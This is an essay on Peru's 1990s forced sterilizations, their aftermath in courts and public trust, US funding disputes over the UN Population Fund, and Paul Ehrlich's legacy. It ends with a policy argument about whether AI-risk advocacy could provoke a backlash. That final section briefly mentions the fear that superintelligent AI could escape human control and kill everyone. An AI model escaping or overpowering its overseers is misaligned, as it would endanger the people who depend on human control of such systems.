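Giulia Tamayo, a lawyer with the Latin American women's rights network CLADEM, came across the campaign while investigating how public hospitals treated women. She collected testimony and evidence of quotas in the countryside and published her findings in *Silencio y complicidad* (1998) and *Nada personal* (1999). She received threats and later moved to Spain. Peruvian newspapers began reporting deaths and quotas around the end of 1997, and the *New York Times* followed in February 1998.

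Publicity quickly curbed the campaign while Fujimori was still in office. The ministry revised its guidelines in 1998 and required at least 72 hours between counselling and surgery. Tubectomies fell by about three quarters, from about 110,000 in 1997 to 26,000 in 1998.

Opponents of abortion, as well as feminists, exposed the campaign. *International Pressure Forces Peru To End Sterilization Program*, published by the Catholic campaign group C-Fam, describes briefings in Washington by the Population Research Institute, an American group opposed to abortion and to population programmes. Héctor Chávez Chuchón, who led a regional doctors' federation, was also involved. The briefings helped bring about new conditions on American aid, which the next section covers. C-Fam reported that Peru had promised to end the programme completely, but public clinics performed about 43,000 more tubectomies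 in 1999 and 2000.

These groups objected to much more than coercion, but that does not make their evidence false. Chávez Chuchón had lost a job in a public hospital for refusing to take part in the campaign.

### Solari and Carbone

Fujimori fled to Japan in November 2000 amid a corruption scandal. A transitional government ran the country until July 2001 and, in its last weeks, added emergency contraceptive pills to the methods that public clinics were supposed to offer. The pills, taken soon after sex, work mainly by delaying ovulation.

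The new president, Alejandro Toledo, appointed Luis Solari, a doctor with close ties to conservative Catholic groups, as health minister. In September 2001 Solari announced an investigation into the sterilizations. Chávez Chuchón, by then a member of Congress, led a congressional inquiry, and in August 2002 he filed charges, including genocide, against Fujimori and three former health ministers.

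Solari and Fernando Carbone, who succeeded him in January 2002 and held similar views, also used the ministry to restrict contraception. They did not distribute the emergency pills, although official guidelines required clinics to offer them. Carbone argued that the pills might cause abortions and so violate the constitution. The ministry stopped running family planning as a separate programme and dropped much of the language of reproductive rights. Women's groups reported that clinics ran short of contraceptives and that women who asked for sterilization found it hard to get.

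Because of the abuses, the ministers could argue persuasively that limits on contraception would protect poor women, and anyone who defended the state's family planning service had to explain what it had done in 1997. Peru's opponents of contraception were largely right about the facts, but they were wrong to treat the abuses as evidence against the service itself. The targets, the pressure and the lack of information had caused the harm.

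Solari and Carbone would probably have tried to restrict contraception without the scandal. The Church and its allies had opposed sterilization before the campaign began, and the abuses were no reason to withhold a pill that women ask for themselves. But the scandal weakened resistance to the restrictions, because Fujimori had discredited the officials who ran the service and embarrassed the feminists who had supported the 1995 law.

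National surveys are consistent with a modest setback. The share of married women using modern methods fell from about 50 per cent in 2000 to 47 or 48 per cent in the mid-2000s, while more couples relied on traditional methods such as periodic abstinence. Use of modern methods later recovered. Carbone left office in mid-2003, and the ministry began distributing emergency contraception the following year. In 2009 the Constitutional Tribunal barred public clinics from giving it out free. Pharmacies could still sell it, so the ban mainly affected women who could not afford to buy it. Courts provisionally restored free distribution in 2016, and the tribunal accepted it in 2023.

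### The feminists' dilemma

Tamayo's findings put women's organizations in a difficult position. Some had campaigned for legal sterilization, and some worked with the health ministry or ran projects with American aid money. Condemning the programme loudly would help the bishops, who wanted sterilization banned again, but keeping quiet would abandon the women whose rights the organizations claimed to defend. Several groups were slow to speak out, and critics have faulted them for it ever since.

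After 2001 they had to argue for punishing Fujimori's officials while opposing the minister investigating those officials. The position was consistent, because pressuring women into sterilization and refusing them contraceptive pills both deny them the right to decide. But it took longer to explain than "the programme helped women" or "family planning was genocide".

Most organizations that kept supporting the victims made this harder argument. The feminist group Demus and the Center for Reproductive Rights, which campaigns for access to contraception and abortion, helped bring the Ramos case. In *Inter-American Court Finds Peru Guilty of Forced Sterilization* (2026), the Center welcomed the judgment as an advance for reproductive autonomy.

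### What the news did to the use of health services

*Policymaking, trust, and the demand for public services* (León-Ciliotta, Zejcirovic and Fernández Bazán, 2025) is the most thorough study of the campaign's after-effects, and examines how women behaved once the abuses were widely known. The three economists dated disclosure to 2001, when the new government began its investigation, because Fujimori had kept most of the story off television and out of the newspapers.

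The researchers measured each municipality's exposure with the justice ministry's register, which opened in 2015. A woman who registers receives legal, psychological and medical help but no money. By 2021 the register listed 6,794 women from about a fifth of Peru's 1,874 municipalities. The researchers measured outcomes with national health surveys from 1991 to 2017, which covered about 330,000 women aged 15 to 49.

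Like the Indian studies, this one uses difference-in-differences, comparing changes after 2001 in municipalities with more and fewer registered victims. The researchers also allowed each province to follow its own trend. The table gives their estimates for municipalities with at least one registered victim, with standard errors in brackets. The last column adds controls that let municipalities follow different paths depending on their fertility, employment and indigenous population in 1993.

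| Outcome | Main estimate | With extra controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman uses contraception (average 55%) | −4.7 points (0.9) | −1.2 points (0.9) |
| Prenatal and delivery care, index | −0.12 standard deviations (0.02) | −0.04 (0.02) |
| Child health, index | −0.05 standard deviations (0.02) | −0.05 (0.02) |

The care index combines prenatal check-ups, giving birth outside the home and having a trained attendant. The child health index combines recent illness, height and weight. Among children who had recently been ill, treatment at public facilities also fell by 6.3 percentage points, from an average of 37 per cent, while private treatment rose by 3.3 points. So about half of the lost public visits moved to private providers, and some Indian families seem to have made a similar switch.

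The estimated losses grew over time. León-Ciliotta and colleagues published separate effects for each survey year, measured by the number of registered victims. In a municipality with 18 victims, about the average among those with any, their coefficients imply that contraceptive use was 3 points lower in 2004 and 8 points lower in 2017 than it would otherwise have been. (An earlier draft stated that 10 per cent more registered victims lowered contraceptive use by 0.7 per cent. Its own coefficient implies only about 0.2 per cent.)

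Fujimori's party also lost votes. In places with 18 registered victims, its vote in municipal elections was about 4.6 points lower after 2001, though its chance of winning did not change. In a separate opinion survey, people in more affected places became more likely to distrust the government, the public administration and the courts, but their trust in the church, the police, the army and other people did not change. This is good evidence that people blamed the institutions responsible, and it is more direct than any evidence in the Indian studies.

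### How far the study can be trusted

The estimates draw on nearly two thousand municipalities, which provide far more independent evidence than Sur's comparisons between Indian states. Women in the more and less affected municipalities also followed similar trends before 2001. Excluding sterilized women barely changes the results, so women who no longer needed contraception do not fully explain the drop in its use.

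A more serious problem is that the extra controls cut the effect on contraceptive use by three quarters, to a level that could easily be due to chance, and the effect on prenatal and delivery care by about two thirds. Measuring exposure by the number of victims leaves both effects statistically significant but much smaller. Part of the main result therefore probably reflects how poor, high-fertility municipalities were already likely to change. The effect also keeps growing for 17 years after the news, which looks more like a slow divergence between places than a reaction to a scandal.

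Another difficulty is that the surveys have a gap between 2000 and 2004, which includes all of Solari and Carbone's time in office. In 2001 public facilities supplied 79 per cent of modern contraceptives in Peru. If the ministry's restrictions reduced supply most in the places that had depended most on its campaign, contraceptive use there would have fallen even if women trusted the clinics. The researchers found no drop in the number of clinics, doctors or nurses, but a fully staffed clinic can run out of pills. Shortages do not easily explain why mothers took sick children elsewhere, or why the losses continued after Carbone left. But restrictions imposed by the programme's opponents may have caused some of the early fall in contraceptive use that the study attributes to distrust.

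Speakers of Quechua, the main indigenous language, made up 48 per cent of the register, but surprisingly, Quechua-speaking women did not reduce their use of contraception or maternity care after 2001. They may have known about the abuses since 1997 and learned nothing new from the investigation. Their children's health still worsened about as much as other children's, which is hard to attribute to mothers avoiding clinics.

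León-Ciliotta and colleagues attribute the overall result to disappointment among Fujimori's supporters, because the effects were concentrated in municipalities where his party won an above-median share of the vote in 1998. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good for maternity care, but for contraception, the difference between his strongholds and other places disappears once they account for language, education, rural residence and radio reception.

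Distrust did not spread to everything the clinics offered. The share of children who had received all the recommended vaccines showed no clear change. Only the tuberculosis vaccine, which babies receive soon after birth, became less common, and an increase in home births could explain that. The Indian evidence of lasting distrust is strongest for vaccination, but Peru is a reason not to assume that a sterilization scandal will always put parents off vaccines.

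### The courts, to December 2026

Peru first paid compensation in the Mestanza case. In a 2003 settlement, the state accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $10,000 each to Mestanza's husband and seven children, along with money for a home and medical care. It also promised to prosecute those responsible.

Prosecutors had opened a wider investigation in 2002, then shelved and reopened it several times. Hearings against Fujimori and his former health ministers began in March 2021, but a higher court later annulled the proceedings, and the case went back to prosecutors. Fujimori died in September 2024.

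The Inter-American Court decided the Ramos case on 25 November 2025 and announced its ruling in March 2026. The ruling was the court's first on Peru's forced sterilizations, according to Newsday (2026). The judges found that Peru had violated Ramos's rights to life, health and equality, among others, and that 23 years was far too long for the criminal case against the officials responsible. They ordered the state to investigate her death, apologize publicly, pay for her family's psychological treatment and provide scholarships.

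The court also ordered Peru to write new rules on informed consent, set up a way for patients to complain, and adopt a national policy on sexual and reproductive health. These orders aimed to improve family planning services and ensure real consent, whereas Solari and Carbone had responded to the abuses by restricting contraception.

On 22 October 2026 prosecutors shelved the wider case because they judged that the time limit for prosecution had passed. Jara reports that in their 6,100-page file they named 4,172 victims and 52 suspects, and accepted that doctors had systematically operated without consent in 22 of Peru's 24 departments. The Ramos judgment had expressly forbidden Peru to apply time limits or amnesties. Lawyers for the victims are challenging the decision in Peru and have asked the Inter-American Court to review it.

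*Cidh exige revertir el archivo del caso de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú* (Eljuri, 2026) reports that the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has also called on Peru to reverse the decision and continue the investigation. The reparations ordered in March go to Ramos's family. Most of the women on the register have received no compensation, and no court has convicted Fujimori or any of his ministers over the campaign.

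## What coercion cost the population movement abroad

The consequences of coercion varied widely among the foreign governments, foundations and UN agencies that had supported family planning in India, China and Peru. The United States has withheld funding from the UN Population Fund, the main UN agency in the field, in about half of the years since 1985 over coercion in China, although official investigators never found that the agency knowingly took part. Paul Ehrlich, an American biologist who had urged his government to help India with compulsory sterilization, later won some of the richest prizes in science.

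### Mexico City, 1984

The United States helped launch the Fund in 1969 and at first supplied nearly 80 per cent of its money. By 1984 the American share had fallen to about 27 per cent, or $38 million, because other countries were giving more. The Fund had started working in China around 1980, helping the government collect population data and improve maternal health and family planning services.

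At a UN population conference in Mexico City in August 1984, Ronald Reagan's administration announced two new rules. The first, now called the Mexico City Policy, required foreign non-governmental organizations that received American family planning money to certify that they would not perform abortions or "actively promote" them as a method of family planning, even with money from other donors. Congress had already barred the use of American aid for abortions in 1973, according to *The Mexico City Policy* (2017), an explainer that the American health research group KFF keeps up to date. But until 1984 a clinic could take American money and still offer abortions, as long as it paid for them from a separate account.

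The second rule required the Fund to give "concrete assurances" that it did not take part in or pay for abortion or coercive family planning. Blanchfield (2008) writes in *The U.N. Population Fund*, a report for Congress, that the administration held back $19 million until it received the assurances.

### The Kemp–Kasten amendment

In March 1985 the American aid agency, USAID, reviewed the Fund's programmes and found no involuntary abortion in them. It still withheld $10 million of the $46 million that Congress had set aside for the Fund, to show disapproval of coercion in China. The Fund spent roughly $10 million in China each year.

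The administration asked Congress to let it give the $10 million to other family planning groups. Congress instead passed the Kemp–Kasten amendment, which it has renewed every year since. The amendment bars American funds for any organization that the president judges "supports or participates in the management of" a programme of coercive abortion or involuntary sterilization.

Congress did not define "supports". Jack Kemp, the Republican who proposed the amendment in the House, wanted it to cover collecting data for a coercive programme, training its managers and publicizing it. By that standard, a foreign statistician advising China on its census might be supporting coercion. Reagan's officials adopted Kemp's reading in September 1985 and ruled against the Fund. They said the Fund could receive money again if it left China, if China began punishing abuses, or if the Fund radically changed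 its work there, for example by supplying only contraceptives. A campaign group sued, but in 1986 a court upheld the decision as a reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

In 1993, Bill Clinton's administration used the same ambiguity to reach the opposite result, arguing that the law applied only to organizations that knowingly and intentionally supported coercion, and that the Fund did not. Presidents have disagreed more about what the amendment means than about what the Fund did in China.

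Peru's sterilization campaign led Congress to pass a more precise rule in October 1998, an amendment by Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt. Projects that receive American family planning money may not set quotas for the number of people who accept contraception, pay staff for meeting such quotas, or deny benefits to people who refuse it. They must also give patients understandable information about the method they choose. The rule addresses what had gone wrong in Peru's clinics without cutting off funding to the organizations that ran them.

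### The 2002 investigation

George W. Bush's first budget included $25 million for the Fund. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, told Congress that the Fund did "invaluable work", according to the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports access to contraception and abortion. Congress approved up to $34 million.

By then two teams had come back from Sihui, a county in southern China where the Fund was working, with opposite conclusions. The Population Research Institute, the anti-abortion group that had campaigned against Peru's programme, spent four days there in September 2001 interviewing people who described forced abortions, fines and imprisonment, and it accused the Fund of complicity. In October a team sponsored by the Fund spent six days in Beijing, Sihui and another county, interviewed officials, and concluded that the Fund was helping to move China away from coercion.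 Each sponsor had an interest in the answer, but both teams could have been right about what they saw, since officials may have kept abusing people in a county where the Fund was urging them to stop.

Bush put the money on hold, and in May 2002 the State Department sent three investigators to China for two weeks under William Brown, a former ambassador. They found no evidence that the Fund had "knowingly supported or participated in" managing coercive abortion or involuntary sterilization. They also found that China's population programmes remained coercive in law and practice, even in the counties where the Fund worked. They recommended releasing the $34 million but giving no American money to population programmes in China until all coercion ended.

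Powell rejected the first recommendation in July. His department reasoned that the Fund could break the law without knowing it was supporting coercion. The department thought the computers and data-processing equipment the Fund had paid for helped Chinese officials fine families for extra children and press women into abortions. That is plausible, since enforcement depended on records of who had given birth, but the same equipment could also help a clinic run a voluntary service.

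The Fund weakened its own case in its statement on the decision. UNFPA (2002) quoted the investigators as finding no evidence that it had supported coercion, but left out the word "knowingly", which was the point on which Powell and his investigators disagreed. National Catholic Register's *U.N. Population Fund Ignores U.S. Alarm* pointed out the omission.

Three people on a two-week visit could easily have missed abuses that local officials wanted to hide. However, a group of British MPs in 2002 and an interfaith delegation in 2003 also concluded that the Fund was pushing China towards voluntary methods. When the Trump administration cut off the money in 2017, it conceded that it had no evidence that the Fund was directly involved in the abuses.

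### Forty years of withdrawals and restorations

The table tracks the American contribution to the Fund's core budget, which the Fund can spend on any of its activities. Blanchfield, Collins-Chase and Lum (2022) summarize presidents' stated reasons up to 2022 in *The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA)*.

| Fiscal years | President | Core money | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | Reagan | $36 million of $46 million | To show disapproval of coercion in China |
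| 1986–93 | Reagan, George H. W. Bush | None | The Fund took part in managing a coercive programme |
| 1994–2001 | Clinton | $20–40 million a year, but none in 1999 | The Fund did not knowingly or intentionally support coercion |
| 2002–08 | George W. Bush | None | The Fund's work made China's coercion more effective |
| 2009–16 | Obama | About $42 million a year | Commitment to family planning and women's health |
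| 2017–20 | Trump | None | The Fund worked with China's family planning agency |
| 2021–24 | Biden | About $30 million a year | The Fund's work against violence towards women |
| 2025 | Trump | None | The Fund's work in China |

KFF's *UNFPA Funding and Kemp-Kasten* (2017, updated April 2026) reports that presidents used the amendment against the Fund in 20 of 41 fiscal years. Its table shows 21 years without money, and the counts differ partly because Congress, not a president, blocked the 1999 contribution. No president has applied the amendment to any other organization.

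For a long time the Fund could manage without American money. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.N. Population Fund*, a 2010 edition of Blanchfield's report, shows that the Fund's income rose from $373 million in 2002 to $845 million in 2008 without any American contribution. The Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and other donors gave more. In 2019 the Fund again kept its core budget steady by appealing to other governments, although it missed other fundraising goals.

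Family planning as a whole lost even less, because the government usually moved the withheld money to other family planning and maternal health projects. KFF's *The U.S. Government and International Family Planning & Reproductive Health Efforts* reports that total American funding rose for about three decades and then stayed near $600 million a year. Inflation has since reduced the value of that sum, but Congress has kept funding family planning.

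The cuts of 2025 were much larger. In 2024 the United States had been the Fund's biggest donor, giving $231.8 million, of which $201.3 million was for particular projects outside the core budget. The Brussels Times' *The US denies UN agency funding to provide care to pregnant women* reports that Washington had cut $377 million of support since February 2025. Washington invoked Kemp–Kasten only on 8 May, so it had cut most of that money before any official ruling about coercion.

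The Fund replied that the ruling rested on "unfounded claims" that the American government itself had disproved, according to Global Issues' *UNFPA calls on US to reconsider ban on future funding* (2025). The Fund's reply slightly overstates the case. American investigators had cleared it of knowingly supporting coercion, but Republican administrations since 2002 have held that unknowing help, or simply working with the Chinese agency, is enough to bar funding.

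Congress later cancelled the 2025 contribution. According to PAI, an American reproductive rights advocacy group, Congress again assigned the Fund $32.5 million for 2026, within a family planning budget of $607.5 million. KFF expected Trump to withhold that money too.

### What the rules did to contraception and abortion

Researchers have measured the effects of the Mexico City Policy better than those of the cuts to the Fund. The most informative study, by Nina Brooks, Eran Bendavid and Grant Miller, was published in 2019 and covers 26 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Some of these countries depended heavily on American family planning aid, so the policy should have affected them most. The researchers compared changes in these countries with changes in the less dependent ones when George W. Bush reinstated the policy in 2001 and when Barack Obama ended it in 2009.

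While the policy was in force, women in the more dependent countries had about 40 per cent more abortions than expected from the comparison. Their use of modern contraception was about 14 per cent lower, and they had about 12 per cent more pregnancies. This is probably because organizations that refused the condition also lost money for contraceptives, and some women who went without them became pregnant and had abortions.

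*Potential Impacts of Roe v. Wade repeal on Sexual and Reproductive Health* notes that the pattern reversed when the policy ended. A slow divergence between the two groups of countries is therefore an unlikely cause. The size of the effect on abortion is less certain, because women often don't report abortions to interviewers. If the rate of underreporting stayed constant, the estimated percentage change would still be about right, but the estimated number of abortions would be far too low.

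Organizations that accept the condition may also cut services. *Investigating the early impact of the Trump Administration's Global Gag Rule*, a study of Uganda, describes a "chilling effect", in which staff stop offering permitted services for fear of breaking the rules. These cuts could matter more than the lost grants, because few organizations refuse the condition. American government auditors found that between May 2017 and September 2018 the policy applied to more than 1,300 health projects, and organizations refused the condition in only 54 cases, worth $153 million.

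No comparable estimate exists for Kemp–Kasten. In 2017, after the United States cut funding over birth limits in China, Fund officials said the cuts forced them to reduce work in many countries, especially those with small budgets. In 2019 the Fund closed more than 100 facilities for pregnant women and new mothers in Yemen for lack of money.

### Coercion or abortion?

The Mexico City Policy cannot be a response to coercion, because it penalizes organizations that provide abortions to women who ask for them. The text of Kemp–Kasten is about coercion, but its use has followed American elections much more closely than events in China. Clinton restored funding for the UN Population Fund while Chinese officials were harshly enforcing birth limits under the "one-veto rule". Trump withdrew it in 2025, when China was paying parents to have children. Reports of forced sterilization in Xinjiang gave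 the later decisions some basis but cannot explain why almost every change came with a new party in the White House.

The American contribution to the Fund rose from $20 million in 1976 to $29 million in 1977, as news of India's sterilization drive was spreading. Other donors knew about coercion in China and also gave more. Donor governments do not seem to have made large cuts to family planning funding in response to reports of coercion unless opponents of abortion had political power.

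The events of 2002 fit this explanation. According to the Guttmacher Institute, the administration had itself asked for the money, then changed its mind under pressure from Chris Smith, a Republican congressman, and from groups hostile to abortion and birth control. Guttmacher takes the opposite side from those groups, but the sequence of events is not in doubt.

Coercion did have some effect apart from abortion politics. Daniel Inouye, a Democratic senator, was an original sponsor of the amendment, although he later objected to Reagan's use of it. Even when Democrats have funded the Fund, Congress has barred it from spending American money in China and has usually reduced the American contribution by whatever the Fund spends there from other sources. In 2000 and 2001 the reduction was $3.5 million a year, which left $21.5 million. If those reductions are the penalty both parties agreed on,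 coercion alone cost the Fund about a seventh of its American core money, and abortion politics accounted for the rest of its losses.

The two causes also worked together. The Fund does not pay for abortions, and the Mexico City Policy did not originally apply to UN agencies, so the Fund's opponents needed another reason to cut off its funding. Coercion in China provided one, much as the scandal in Peru helped ministers who already wanted to restrict contraception. In January 2026 the Trump administration extended the Mexico City Policy to most non-military foreign aid, including voluntary contributions to international organizations, so opponents may need that reason less from now on. The administration also added bans on promoting what it calls "gender ideology" and "discriminatory equity ideology".

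### The first UN Population Award

In 1983 the Fund presented the UN Population Award for the first time. UNFPA's official list, *award laureates*, gives the winners as Indira Gandhi, who was prime minister again by then, and Qian Xinzhong, the head of China's family planning commission. Each received $12,500.

When Qian Xinzhong and Indira Gandhi shared the United Nations Population Award in 1983, Qian was leading China's mass sterilization campaign. His government replaced him that December. Gandhi's sterilization drive had ended six years earlier, and her award may have been for the programme she rebuilt after 1980, but the judges must have known about the Emergency.

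Theodore Schultz, an economist who advised the agency, publicly condemned the choice. According to *United Nations Population Award*, he alleged that it ignored expert advice and endorsed countries with aggressive population policies. Authoritarian rulers still won the prize after his protest. President Ershad of Bangladesh, a general who had taken power in a coup, won in 1987, and President Soeharto of Indonesia won in 1989.

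### Paul Ehrlich's prizes

Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He discussed a plan to sterilize every Indian man with three or more children, and thought the United States should have offered helicopters, vehicles, surgical instruments and doctors. "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause," he wrote, in a passage quoted in psychiatrist Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*.

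India carried out its sterilization drive, but the famines Ehrlich had predicted never happened. In 1990 he won a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, together worth about $1.5 million, and the Royal Society elected him in 2012. Asked in 2015 whether he stood by his book, he said that his language would now be "even more apocalyptic".

These honours show that Ehrlich's views on India did not disqualify him. They don't show that the judges approved of compulsory sterilization, since he was also a distinguished biologist who helped found the study of coevolution, how species shape one another's evolution.

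Paul Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and assessments of him were sharply divided. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* called him "a giant in his field". Nater (2026), in *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*, praised his part in launching the population movement. He had co-founded her organization, then called Zero Population Growth, in 1968. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, described him as a crusader who believed scientists had a duty to speak out.

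Critics concentrated on Paul Ehrlich's forecasts. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) opened with the famines he predicted, which never came. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, contrasted his forecasts with today's very low birth rates in much of Asia and Europe.

Some writers held Paul Ehrlich partly responsible for coercion. Dorling, in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, called him one of the most influential scientists of the twentieth century, but wrote that his overemphasis on population growth had also influenced oppressive policies. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* went further and wrongly traced the roots of India's programme to his book, which came out 16 years after the programme began. Ehrlich encouraged compulsory sterilization,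 but it was not his idea. Indian officials were already considering it, and Sripati Chandrasekhar, who became a health minister in India in 1967, had proposed it for men with three children.

### Why eugenics and not environmentalism?

In his essay, Alexander asks why coercive sterilization ruined the reputation of one movement and not another. Most of the essay is a dialogue between fictional characters about eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by influencing who has children. Beroe thinks voluntary eugenics, such as a sperm bank for gifted donors, would be harmless. Adraste replies that Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded the movement, also wanted it to be voluntary, but that his followers sterilized people by force. One victim was Carrie Buck, an American schoolgirl whom the state classed as mentally disabled although she had been on the honour roll. Adraste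 would rather people avoided the subject, and says she would oppose any other idea with such a record.

Alexander then interrupts to say that she would not. He argues that Galton's ideas led to several hundred thousand forced sterilizations, which Galton did not support, while Ehrlich's led to several million, which Ehrlich did support. Yet University College London took Galton's name off a building in 2020, when Ehrlich was still receiving honours. Alexander concludes that society objects to coercive sterilization only when eugenics is involved.

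Alexander's comparison of numbers is roughly right. The United States sterilized between 60,000 and 150,000 people under eugenic laws, and Nazi Germany about 400,000. India performed more than 8 million operations in 1976–77, and his guess that well under half were voluntary is reasonable, although nobody has counted. But the comparison leaves out the Nazi campaign against disabled people, which killed about 300,000, as Adraste says early in the dialogue. Most people also associate eugenics with the Holocaust. Sterilization alone might not have made the word "eugenics" unusable.

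Indian voters removed a government partly because it had coerced people into sterilization, and the U.S. Congress passed a law against funding such coercion. People blamed politicians, health workers and the UN Population Fund, but few thought to blame environmentalists.

When the dialogue resumes, Beroe says that environmentalism should be ten times as discredited as eugenics, because its supporters forcibly sterilized ten times as many people "in its name". The record does not support the claim that they acted in its name. India's ministers wanted to lower the birth rate mainly to reduce poverty, and Sanjay Gandhi's officials were trying to please him. Alexander also blames Western pressure, writing that President Lyndon Johnson tied food aid to sterilization and that the World Bank made its help during the Emergency conditional on more sterilizations. Such pressure may have raised the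 national total, but it does not explain why the drive was fiercest in the states where Sanjay had most influence. The World Bank was also not an environmental group.

Adraste replies that anyone can distinguish sterilizing people from saving whales. Beroe answers that forced sterilization is just as easy to distinguish from a sperm bank. The two cases are logically alike, but the abuse was closer to the purpose of eugenics than to that of environmentalism. Eugenics was about who should have children, so sterilization was one of its central methods. A campaigner for clean rivers could ignore Ehrlich's chapter on India without giving up any of their aims.

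Adraste next argues that, on the wider record, environmentalism has many successes and eugenics many failures. Beroe objects that people choose examples to suit their prejudices. She cites Dor Yeshorim, a service that screens Jewish couples for dangerous inherited diseases, as a success for eugenics, and opposition to nuclear power as a damaging failure for environmentalism. Her first example partly supports Adraste, though. Genetic screening is widely accepted, but it survived by abandoning the name "eugenics", which hardly anyone who offers it uses.

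Beroe then proposes that both movements are broad enough to contain good and evil ideas, and that the evil ones should not count against the good. This describes what happened to environmentalism fairly well, except that the movement never formally rejected compulsory sterilization and mostly just stopped talking about it. The family planning movement did reject it. At a UN conference in Cairo in 1994, 179 governments replaced population targets with the right of couples to decide freely how many children to have. The Fund reorganized its work in China around that principle, but Republican presidents kept cutting off its money. Whether a movement survives a bad idea may therefore depend less on whether it rejects the idea than on whether it has powerful enemies.

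Adraste still thinks some slopes are slippery, and Beroe concedes that atrocities rightly make people wary of anything similar. In India, China and Peru, coercion grew out of quotas that put local officials' pay or careers at risk, so people should be more wary of quotas than of family planning or concern for the environment. Peru's government set such quotas two years after the Cairo conference, while speaking of women's rights. Beroe insists only that past atrocities should rarely be a reason to forbid an opinion, because a society that bans opinions loses its ability to correct mistakes, and Alexander agrees.

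In a footnote, a third character, Coria, defends Ehrlich outright. She says he sincerely expected catastrophe and took his case to governments, which considered it democratically and agreed. India did not decide that way, since Gandhi's government ran the drive under emergency rule and no law authorized compulsion. Coria's defence also conflicts with Ehrlich's own forecast that the famines of the 1970s would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", which implies that sterilization could not have prevented them. Alexander rejects Coria's conclusion but admits he finds it hard to say what governments may do in an emergency without either accepting her view or denying them most of their powers.

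## The argument that AI risk advocates could repeat the pattern

AI risk advocates campaign for limits on artificial intelligence because they think it could cause a catastrophe. Many fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might escape human control and kill everyone. Critics have compared them to Paul Ehrlich, usually to argue that the catastrophe will not happen. The history of forced sterilization suggests a different worry, which would apply even if the advocates were right about the danger. Governments acting on their warnings might coerce people so harshly that the public turned against all AI safety measures.

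### How overreach could discredit modest measures

The argument starts from the size of the feared disaster. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 800,000 lives on average, which seems to justify jailing a few hundred programmers who refuse to stop work. The same calculation would justify far worse things, because almost any harm to individuals looks small next to extinction. Ehrlich reasoned about famine in much the same way.

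People resent coercion, and their resentment may spread to things that weren't coercive. After India's sterilization drive, some families seem to have avoided vaccinators as well as family planning workers. Similarly, people who suffered under a harsh AI law might come to oppose whatever else its enforcers did, or anything called "AI safety". Advocates could then lose testing of powerful models before release, reporting of accidents to the government, and rules to protect models from theft. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. If a backlash killed measures like this one, advocates would have less protection than if they had sought a milder law.

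This argument applies whether or not the forecast of catastrophe is true. Losing a testing programme would matter little if AI is harmless but could be disastrous if AI is as dangerous as the advocates think, so the people who believe the forecast have the most reason to worry about a backlash. Indian voters in 1977 were angry with policemen and clerks rather than with Ehrlich's forecast of famine, and they would probably have been just as angry if a famine had been on its way.

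False forecasts also don't always lead to a backlash. China's leaders based the one-child limit on dubious projections and kept it for 35 years.

### Who has made the comparison

*Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), published by Pessimists Archive, makes the most direct comparison with Ehrlich. It appeared days after *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He wanted governments to track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and to be willing to enforce a ban by bombing rogue data centres.

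The essay mainly argues that Yudkowsky is wrong, just as Ehrlich was. It also makes the first half of the backlash argument, that frightening forecasts lead to coercion. It says that the governments of India and China adopted Ehrlich's ideas and that this led to forced sterilization and the one-child policy. That is too simple, since India's programme was older than his book. The essay does not argue that a backlash could discredit modest safety measures. It instead warns that if AI is limited, people will die for lack of drugs that AI could have helped discover.

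Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, blames both India's and China's policies on followers of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book of computer projections about the collapse of industrial society. This explanation fits China, which had its own computer projections, better than India. Unlike Pessimists Archive, he says such history does not settle whether any particular forecast is true.

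Landau-Taylor does think that AI risk advocacy backfires, but for a different reason, which is that persuading people AI will be enormously powerful encourages them to build it. The first investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, met its founder at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky's arguments inspired the founders of OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expects governments to respond similarly by developing AI for their armed forces. This effect does not depend on coercion, so advocates could not prevent it by asking for milder laws.

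In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, James Lewis claims only that the forecast of AI doom is false. He lists the population bomb among panics that proved unfounded, and warns that exaggerated fear leads to bad policy, mainly rules that hold back the economy. His list also includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. He counts it as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people, but that figure covers only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was not far off.

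Other critics dispute the forecast without mentioning population. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for a worldwide ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replied that you can't ban something that doesn't exist. But governments do this quite often. Many have banned human reproductive cloning, although nobody is known to have cloned a person.

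The critics have so far been wrong about the pace of AI. In 2023 Pessimists Archive doubted that superintelligence was close, and in January 2025 Landau-Taylor saw no reason to expect it soon. Since then AI has mostly improved faster than people predicted. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress.

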